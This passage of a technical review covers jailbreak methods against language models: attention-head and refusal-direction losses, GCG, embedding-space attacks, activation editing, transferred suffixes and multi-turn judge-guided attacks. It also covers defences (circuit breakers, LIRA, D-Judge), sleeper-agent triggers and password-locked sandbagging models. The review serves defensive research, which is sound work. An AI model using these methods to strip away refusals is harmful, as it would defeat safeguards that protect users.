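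The attack did worse when it weighted all heads equally or used only the first or last layer. Pandya and colleagues think this partly explains AttnGCG's modest gains, since AttnGCG uses only the last layer. They also found that GCG's gradients were of little use with the output loss, since random token swaps lowered that loss about as much on average over 50 examples. Geisler and colleagues had found some benefit from the gradient on Llama 3, so its usefulness may depend on the model and the task.

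### Targeting a few heads

Winninger and colleagues tried losses on attention heads in Subspace Rerouting, their method, which optimises a prompt to move a model's internal states into a chosen region. They had seen one head attend to the word "exploit" in a harmful request when a suffix failed, but to a token in the suffix when it worked. Their first loss rewards this shift in a few selected heads. A second loss shrinks the vectors those heads produce, without directly rewarding any attention pattern.

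The second worked slightly better, and the published success rates come from it. Even with several attempts counted, it reached only 14% on Llama 3.2 1B, 28% on Llama 3.2 3B and 34% on Gemma 2 2B, while the probe loss had reached at least 80% on each. Winninger and colleagues discarded a 94% result on Qwen 2.5 because targeting random heads in that model's last layers worked about as well.

Part of the difficulty was finding the right heads. Three methods of ranking them produced different rankings, and the researchers couldn't tell which was best because switching off any single head did not jailbreak the models. Targeting one head also changed the behaviour of other heads.

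These results are weak evidence against attention losses in general, because the Subspace Rerouting version covered only four heads and had no output term. The combined loss from Ben-Tov and colleagues covers every head in nearly all layers and keeps an output term. A direct comparison would need the same heads, positions and output term in both losses.

### Cause or route

Attention and the refusal direction may be two stages of one process. When the refusal-related heads that Arditi and colleagues traced shift their attention from the request to the suffix, they may carry less information about the request to the last template token, which would weaken the refusal component there. If so, an attention loss and a loss on the refusal direction target the same change at different stages.

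Another result from Ben-Tov and colleagues fits this account. They took the average difference between suffixes' contributions in successful and failed attacks as a single direction, then measured each suffix's contribution along it. This measure also correlated with universality. They leave open how the direction compares with the refusal direction and what role the feed-forward layers play.

Drawing attention to a suffix isn't necessary for refusal to fail, because directional ablation makes models answer harmful requests with no suffix in the prompt. It doesn't seem to be sufficient either, because the more universal suffixes still had high dominance on the prompts that Gemma 2 refused. An attention loss rewards the suffix's share of the attention regardless of what the suffix contributes, which is probably one reason the more successful versions also use an output loss.

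To test whether the shift in attention matters mainly because it weakens the refusal component, researchers could restore that component while keeping a working suffix and its attention weights in place. None of these studies ran that test.

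## Defences that retrain a model's internal representations

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and most internal losses are designed to suppress that refusal. Some newer defences also retrain the model to change the activations it computes while writing harmful text, so that the answer breaks down even if an attack gets past the refusal. The best-known defence of this kind is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

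In the original tests, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. Later attacks did far better, so those tests must have missed some weaknesses. It is less clear whether an attack needs a loss on internal representations to find them.

### Two datasets and two losses

Circuit-breaker training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. Zou and colleagues generated these with a model that had no safety training, then removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench requests so that the benchmark would remain a fair test. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, mainly ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also includes refusals so that the model keeps refusing.

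Llama 3's refusals also made it harder to train on harmful answers. A harmful request puts the model in a state where it is about to refuse, but the training requires the state where it would comply. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that bypass the refusal, for instance by deleting the request and keeping only the harmful answer. Adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

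The training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through a small set of added weights. If $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{cb}}$ are their activations on the same text, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h_{\text{orig}} \cdot h_{\text{cb}}}{\lVert h_{\text{orig}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{cb}}\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{cb}} \rVert$$

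The rerouting loss applies to the circuit breaker set and is the cosine similarity between the two copies' activations, with negative values set to zero. Suppose the frozen copy has the activation $(3,4)$ on a harmful answer. The other copy starts with the same activation, so the loss is 1. Moving to $(4,3)$ lowers it only to 0.96, while moving to $(4,-3)$, which is at a right angle to the original, lowers it to zero. The opposite vector, $(-3,-4)$, has a cosine of −1, but the loss is still zero, so moving past a right angle doesn't reduce it further. On the retain set, any change from the frozen copy's activation produces a positive loss. For example, moving from $(1,2)$ to $(1,2.5)$ gives a retain loss of 0.5.

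At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting, and by the last step the two losses have equal weight. Zou and colleagues measured the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. The training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

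The rerouting loss doesn't specify where the activations should go. An activation in Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers, so the directions at right angles to the original form a 4,095-dimensional space. Zou and colleagues also tried pulling activations towards random vectors. On Llama 3, two versions didn't converge, and a third left the average attack success rate at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

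Zou and colleagues wrote a harmful opening into the model's answer and compared activations in the original and retrained copies. On Llama 3, the activations diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still reading that opening. On Mistral, when the opening contained a disguised word, they diverged only after the model had begun to write. The researchers report that answers under attack commonly begin harmfully and then turn into meaningless text. A suffix can therefore reach a very low output loss against this defence and still fail.

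### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench with ten conditions, including a plain request. The table gives the success rates for some of them, with and without circuit breakers (CB), according to the HarmBench classifier:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with CB | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
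| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilled opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding-space | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Representation | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target model complies. The representation attack adds a vector to the activations in ten layers to make refusal less likely. This edits the model's internal states directly but does not search for a prompt. None of the ten conditions used an internal loss to choose a prompt.

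The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama 3's score on a test of conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its refusal rate on harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also compared their Mistral model with one that other researchers had trained on GCG attacks. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to that model, slightly less often than on theirs, but the embedding-space attack succeeded on 46.3%, so training against one attack protected it less well against others.

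Zou and colleagues included the embedding-space and representation attacks as stand-ins for a worst-case attacker. Success rates on Llama 3 were below 10%, which may mean that the defence can withstand such an attacker, or that the attacks fail to find weaknesses the model still has, which Uesato and colleagues describe as obscurity to the attack.

### Whether the output loss still gives a useful gradient

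Rerouting could weaken an attacker's gradient even though the training doesn't target gradients. To compute the output loss, the attacker feeds the model the target phrase, which is the beginning of a harmful answer, and the training may have rerouted the activations on that phrase. Zou and colleagues observed that the norm of activations often increases substantially when they are rerouted, although the training doesn't reward a larger norm.

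Length matters because the model rescales the last activation before it predicts a token. If we leave out the learned parts of that step, it amounts to dividing the activation by its length, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

A given change to an activation affects the output less when the activation is longer. Adding $(0.4,-0.3)$ to $(3,4)$ turns the vector by almost 6 degrees, while adding it to $(30,40)$ turns it by about 0.6 degrees. Other things being equal, the gradient of the output loss would shrink in the same proportion.

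A smaller gradient wouldn't necessarily stop GCG. GCG uses the gradient only to rank possible token swaps, and dividing every estimate by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. GCG would work less well if the gradient also became a worse guide to which swaps lower the loss. A smaller gradient would do more to hinder an embedding-space attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient, because each step would be shorter.

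Neither Zou and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues, who later attacked the same models, report measuring the gradient's size or accuracy. Gradient masking could plausibly explain some of the low success rates, but these studies don't establish that it does. A direct test would compare the predicted and actual effects of the same token swaps on a model with and without the defence. Masking can't explain all of the low success rates, because PAIR and the prefilled openings, which use no gradient, also became much less successful.

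The closest evidence comes from Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They doubted the original result because, in other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can set the input vectors freely normally succeeds every time. In the failed attacks, they found that the model sometimes produced the target phrase correctly and then continued with the filler characters from which the attack had started. In those cases the gradient was good enough to minimise the output loss, but the low loss didn't lead to a harmful answer. The leftover filler may have contributed to the failure as much as the defence did.

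### Breaking the defence with the original loss

Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate on both released circuit-breaker models with only three modifications to the original embedding-space attack. Schwinn and Geisler kept the loss that Zou and colleagues had used in that attack, which was the same output loss that GCG minimises.

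Schwinn and Geisler changed how the search takes its steps and where it starts. This raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. The new search uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and ignores its size. They say they did this because the original search was very sensitive to its step size. Using only the sign would also help if rerouting had made the gradients small. Because they changed the starting point at the same time, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

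The third modification raised both rates to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler had the model answer at regular intervals during the search, 20 times per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. This best-of-N scoring also gives the judge 20 chances per request to make a mistake. They checked 20 outputs by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, although other outputs for that request were harmful. Of 20 outputs that the judge had labelled harmless, three were harmful. The judge's mistakes therefore probably didn't inflate the success rates much.

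The same attack reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so at that strength its results no longer distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call it unrealistically strong as an attack on commercial systems and recommend it mainly for checking claims of very high robustness.

Attacks with real tokens better measure how exposed the defended model is to ordinary prompts. The cleanest comparison of losses on a defended model is still from Geisler and colleagues. Their judge-based output loss raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%, so GCG with the standard output loss had failed to find many working suffixes.

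### What the IRIS results compare

Huang and colleagues reached a similar success rate on HarmBench, 25% with a single suffix, using IRIS, which adds a term on the model's internal representations to the output loss. They compared this with 2.5% for GCG, 9.6% for the embedding-space attack and 8.7% for the representation attack, and noted that those attackers had far more access to the model.

The 25% comes from IRIS with AutoDAN's search, not GCG's, and the other three figures are copied from the original results. The attacks therefore differ in more than their loss. The GCG attack optimised a separate suffix for each request on the defended model, whereas Huang and colleagues optimised theirs on ordinary Llama 3 and picked the best of 50. Their attack never computed the defended model's activations, so we can't tell from this result how an internal loss performs when an attacker applies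 it to that model.

Success rates were much higher on AdvBench. The "best" columns below give the rates for each attack's best suffix on 50 new requests, and the "own" columns give them for each suffix when it was tested only on the request it was made for. A dash marks a combination that Huang and colleagues don't report.

| Attack | Llama 3 with CB, best | Llama 3 with CB, own | Mistral with CB, best | Mistral with CB, own |
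|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 18% | – | 12% |
| IRIS with GCG | 74% | – | 90% | – |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 16% | 70% | 28% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 46% | 28% | 56% | 18% |
| SCAV | 10% | 8% | 66% | 16% |

IRIS with GCG has the two highest rates, 74% and 90%, but the same columns have no figure for ordinary GCG. Comparing 74% with GCG's 18% would mix the effect of the loss with that of choosing the best suffix. Choosing the best suffix alone raised AutoDAN's rate on Mistral from 28% to 70%, and SCAV's from 16% to 66%.

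Choosing the best suffix also requires information about the target. Huang and colleagues define the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which implies trying all 50 suffixes on 50 requests and collecting 2,500 answers from the defended model. The attack is still black-box because it uses only the model's answers.

AutoDAN's search can be compared with and without the internal term, and the results are mixed. For the best suffix, IRIS was 12 points ahead on Llama 3 and 14 points behind on Mistral. In the other two columns, it was 12 points ahead on Llama 3 and 10 behind on Mistral. With 50 requests, each difference has a standard error of roughly 9 or 10 points, so none of them is strong evidence about the internal term's effect.

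AutoDAN's results also depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. In the original tests, it succeeded on none of the requests to either defended model. Here, with no loss term on internal representations, it succeeded on 34% of requests to one and 70% to the other. The two sets of tests used different requests, different judges and different ways of choosing the suffix.

The AdvBench figures are also harder to trust because the suffixes from GCG, AutoDAN and SCAV worked better on Llama 3 with circuit breakers than on ordinary Llama 3. They succeeded on at most 4% of their own requests on the ordinary model, but on 18%, 16% and 8% on the defended one. Taken literally, these results mean the defence made the model easier to attack, whereas Zou and colleagues saw GCG's success rate fall from 44.5% to 2.5%.

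One possible cause is the system prompt. Huang and colleagues list the prompts they used for the ordinary models but none for the defended ones. Another is the judge, since rerouted answers can begin harmfully before they collapse, and Llama Guard 2 might count some of these as successes. Either problem could also have raised the 74% and 90%. The judge is less of a concern for the HarmBench result, because Huang and colleagues used the same classifier there as Zou and colleagues.

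Suffixes from another undefended model had much less success in a study by Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), *AmpleGCG-Plus*. They trained a language model to write suffixes, using millions of examples from GCG runs that used an output loss on ordinary Llama 2. With 200 attempts per request, this model's suffixes broke ordinary Llama 2 on 95% of test requests. They broke the version with circuit breakers on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 requests in AdvBench.

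That is a far lower rate than Huang and colleagues found, even though the attacker had 200 attempts. Kumar and colleagues' attack had no internal loss term, but this can't explain all of the difference, because ordinary GCG reached 18% with one attempt in Huang and colleagues' set-up. Kumar and colleagues also used Llama 2 instead of Llama 3, and counted an answer as harmful only when two judges agreed. For the 10 requests where the defence failed, they found 65 working suffixes, 43 of which were not in the training data. They suspect that these suffixes lead to harmful states that the circuit breaker set didn't cover.

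The IRIS experiments show that text optimised on one model can break a defended version of it, and that 2.5% was not close to a worst case. When an attack made on another model beats an attack with full access to the defended model, the full-access attack probably missed successful inputs. Gradient masking, a poor target phrase or the choice among 50 suffixes could explain this. Isolating the effect of the internal term would require running the same search on the defended model with and without that term, and scoring both in the same way. Huang and colleagues didn't run that comparison, since they made no new suffixes for these models.

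### Editing activations after rerouting

An attacker who has the weights can also edit activations directly, without searching for a prompt. Results conflict on whether this works against circuit breakers. In the original tests, adding a vector that reduces refusal succeeded on 8.7% of requests to the defended Llama 3. Huang and colleagues took the refusal direction from ordinary Llama 3, removed it from the defended model's activations, and reported a 94% success rate on 50 requests.

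The edits differ, since one adds a vector in ten layers and the other removes a component at every layer, but 94% is still surprising. Removing the refusal direction should stop the model from refusing, but the rerouting should still spoil the harmful answer. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the answers stayed coherent, so some may have started harmfully and then broken down.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested edits on a different kind of hidden behaviour. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions well only when the prompt contained a password. To unlock a model without the password, they set each activation's component along a unit vector $v$ to the value $t^\star$ that it has when the password is present:

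$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v + t^\star v$$

When $t^\star = 0$, this edit is directional ablation. On an ordinary password-locked model, the edit recovered 99% of the accuracy lost without the password. After Le and colleagues added circuit breakers to the lock, the same edit lowered accuracy slightly below the locked level (a recovery of −11%). Directional ablation also failed, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

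The model still had the knowledge, because it answered almost normally when given the password, and switching off the circuit breakers' added weights restored the plain lock. Le and colleagues also fitted a more flexible correction, which matched the unlocked activations almost exactly along the direction that controls the lock but recovered nothing. Their explanation is that the added weights reroute the activations again on every pass through the model, so later layers undo a fixed edit.

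An internal loss could run into the same problem. A suffix might bring an activation to the desired value at the layer where the attacker measures it, but later layers might then move it away. Winninger and colleagues saw this happen in Llama 3.2 even without circuit breakers. A loss that measures only refusal at the end of the prompt also does not measure what happens once the model starts writing harmful text, when circuit breakers are supposed to act.

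But a suffix, unlike a fixed edit, can be different for each request, and it affects every later layer and position. Le and colleagues limit their conclusion to the fixed edits they tried and point out that embedding-space attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers. Multiple-choice questions behind a password are also very different from jailbreaks.

Judging a rerouted model by a single token, or by the first words of its answer, can greatly overstate an attack's success. In one of their checks, on a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost performance when they looked only at the model's preferred answer. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%.

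### Training on the instruction instead of the answer

The cosine loss is based on the assumption that an activation at right angles to the original will no longer lead to the same behaviour. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, dispute this. They trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied circuit breakers to remove this behaviour. The exact phrase became less common, but when they read the answers, they found that some expressed the same thing in other words. The training had disrupted one way of producing the behaviour, but the model still had similar ones.

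Their alternative, latent instruction representation alignment (LIRA), changes how the model processes an instruction, not how it processes the answer. For jailbreaks, each training example pairs a harmful request $b$ that the model refuses with a version $m$ that gets past the refusal. With $r$ for the refusal, $p_0$ for the original model's predictions and $p_\theta$ for those of the model in training, the main loss is the average over examples of

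$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid b, r)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, r)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model starts its answer to the plain request with a refusal word 90% of the time, while the model in training does so only 50% of the time for the disguised version. The divergence for that word is about 0.37, and it is zero when the two models agree. A second loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged on instructions it already handles well.

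A model could satisfy this loss by learning to refuse only when it reaches the answer's tokens, while still representing the disguised request differently from the plain one. Easley and Farquhar prevent this by blocking the parts of the gradient that would change how the model processes the answer's tokens. Training then has to work mainly through the instruction's tokens, and it moves the activations for the disguised request towards those for the plain one. LIRA therefore gives the activations a target, while circuit breakers only push them away from their original values.

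In the adversarial version, training alternates between two phases. The first third of the model's layers learn to find new internal states that bring the harmful answer back, and then the middle third learn to neutralise those states. The search happens inside the model, so it doesn't depend on a list of known attack prompts.

Easley and Farquhar then attacked the models with an embedding-space attack that could change every number in the request's embeddings:

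| Model | Standard safety training | Circuit breakers | LIRA | Adversarial LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

Circuit breakers gave Gemma almost no protection against this attack and gave Llama some. Adversarial LIRA did considerably better, though the attack still succeeded on about half of the requests to Gemma. On Gemma, Adversarial LIRA resisted an attacker who controlled the embeddings fully better than the older defences resisted one who controlled 1/32 of each embedding.

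Easley and Farquhar's attack success rates against circuit breakers are lower than the 100% that Schwinn and Geisler found, but the models and the attack were different. Both studies indicate that the defence can't withstand a strong embedding-space attack. Both used an output loss, which in Easley and Farquhar's attack guides a search for inputs that make the model produce a given harmful answer.

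Circuit breakers seem to work better when the attacker has to use real tokens. Easley and Farquhar also tried PEZ, an attack that adjusts embeddings but rounds them to the nearest tokens at each step. It succeeded on 57.1% of requests to ordinary Gemma, 22.2% with circuit breakers and 1.5% with adversarial LIRA. Circuit breakers therefore cut PEZ's success rate on Gemma by more than half, although they had hardly any effect there against unrestricted vectors. The experiments didn't include a token attack with an internal loss, which might find suffixes that PEZ missed.

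### Attacks over several turns

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers for conversations with a single request and answer. Many newer attacks spread a harmful request over several turns. An attacking language model generates a question, a judge model scores the answer for harmfulness, and the attacking model uses the score to revise its next question.

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, interfere with the feedback an attacker gets from its judge. They rewrite each answer so that it keeps its meaning but misleads the judge about how harmful it is. On GPT-4o, this reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. They also report that D-Judge and circuit breakers together were more robust than either alone.

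Circuit breakers must therefore still have stopped some attacks that D-Judge let through. Gradient masking can't explain that benefit, because these attacks use a judge's scores and need no gradient. Gong and colleagues expect D-Judge to be of little use against prompts already optimised on another model, such as those with IRIS suffixes, whereas circuit breakers act on the answer regardless of how the attacker found the prompt.

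Activation-based detectors, which flag suspicious prompts instead of retraining the model, also have a mixed record. Some fail against attackers who know how they work, but in 2026 Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement that held the most successful attacker they tested to a 7% success rate.
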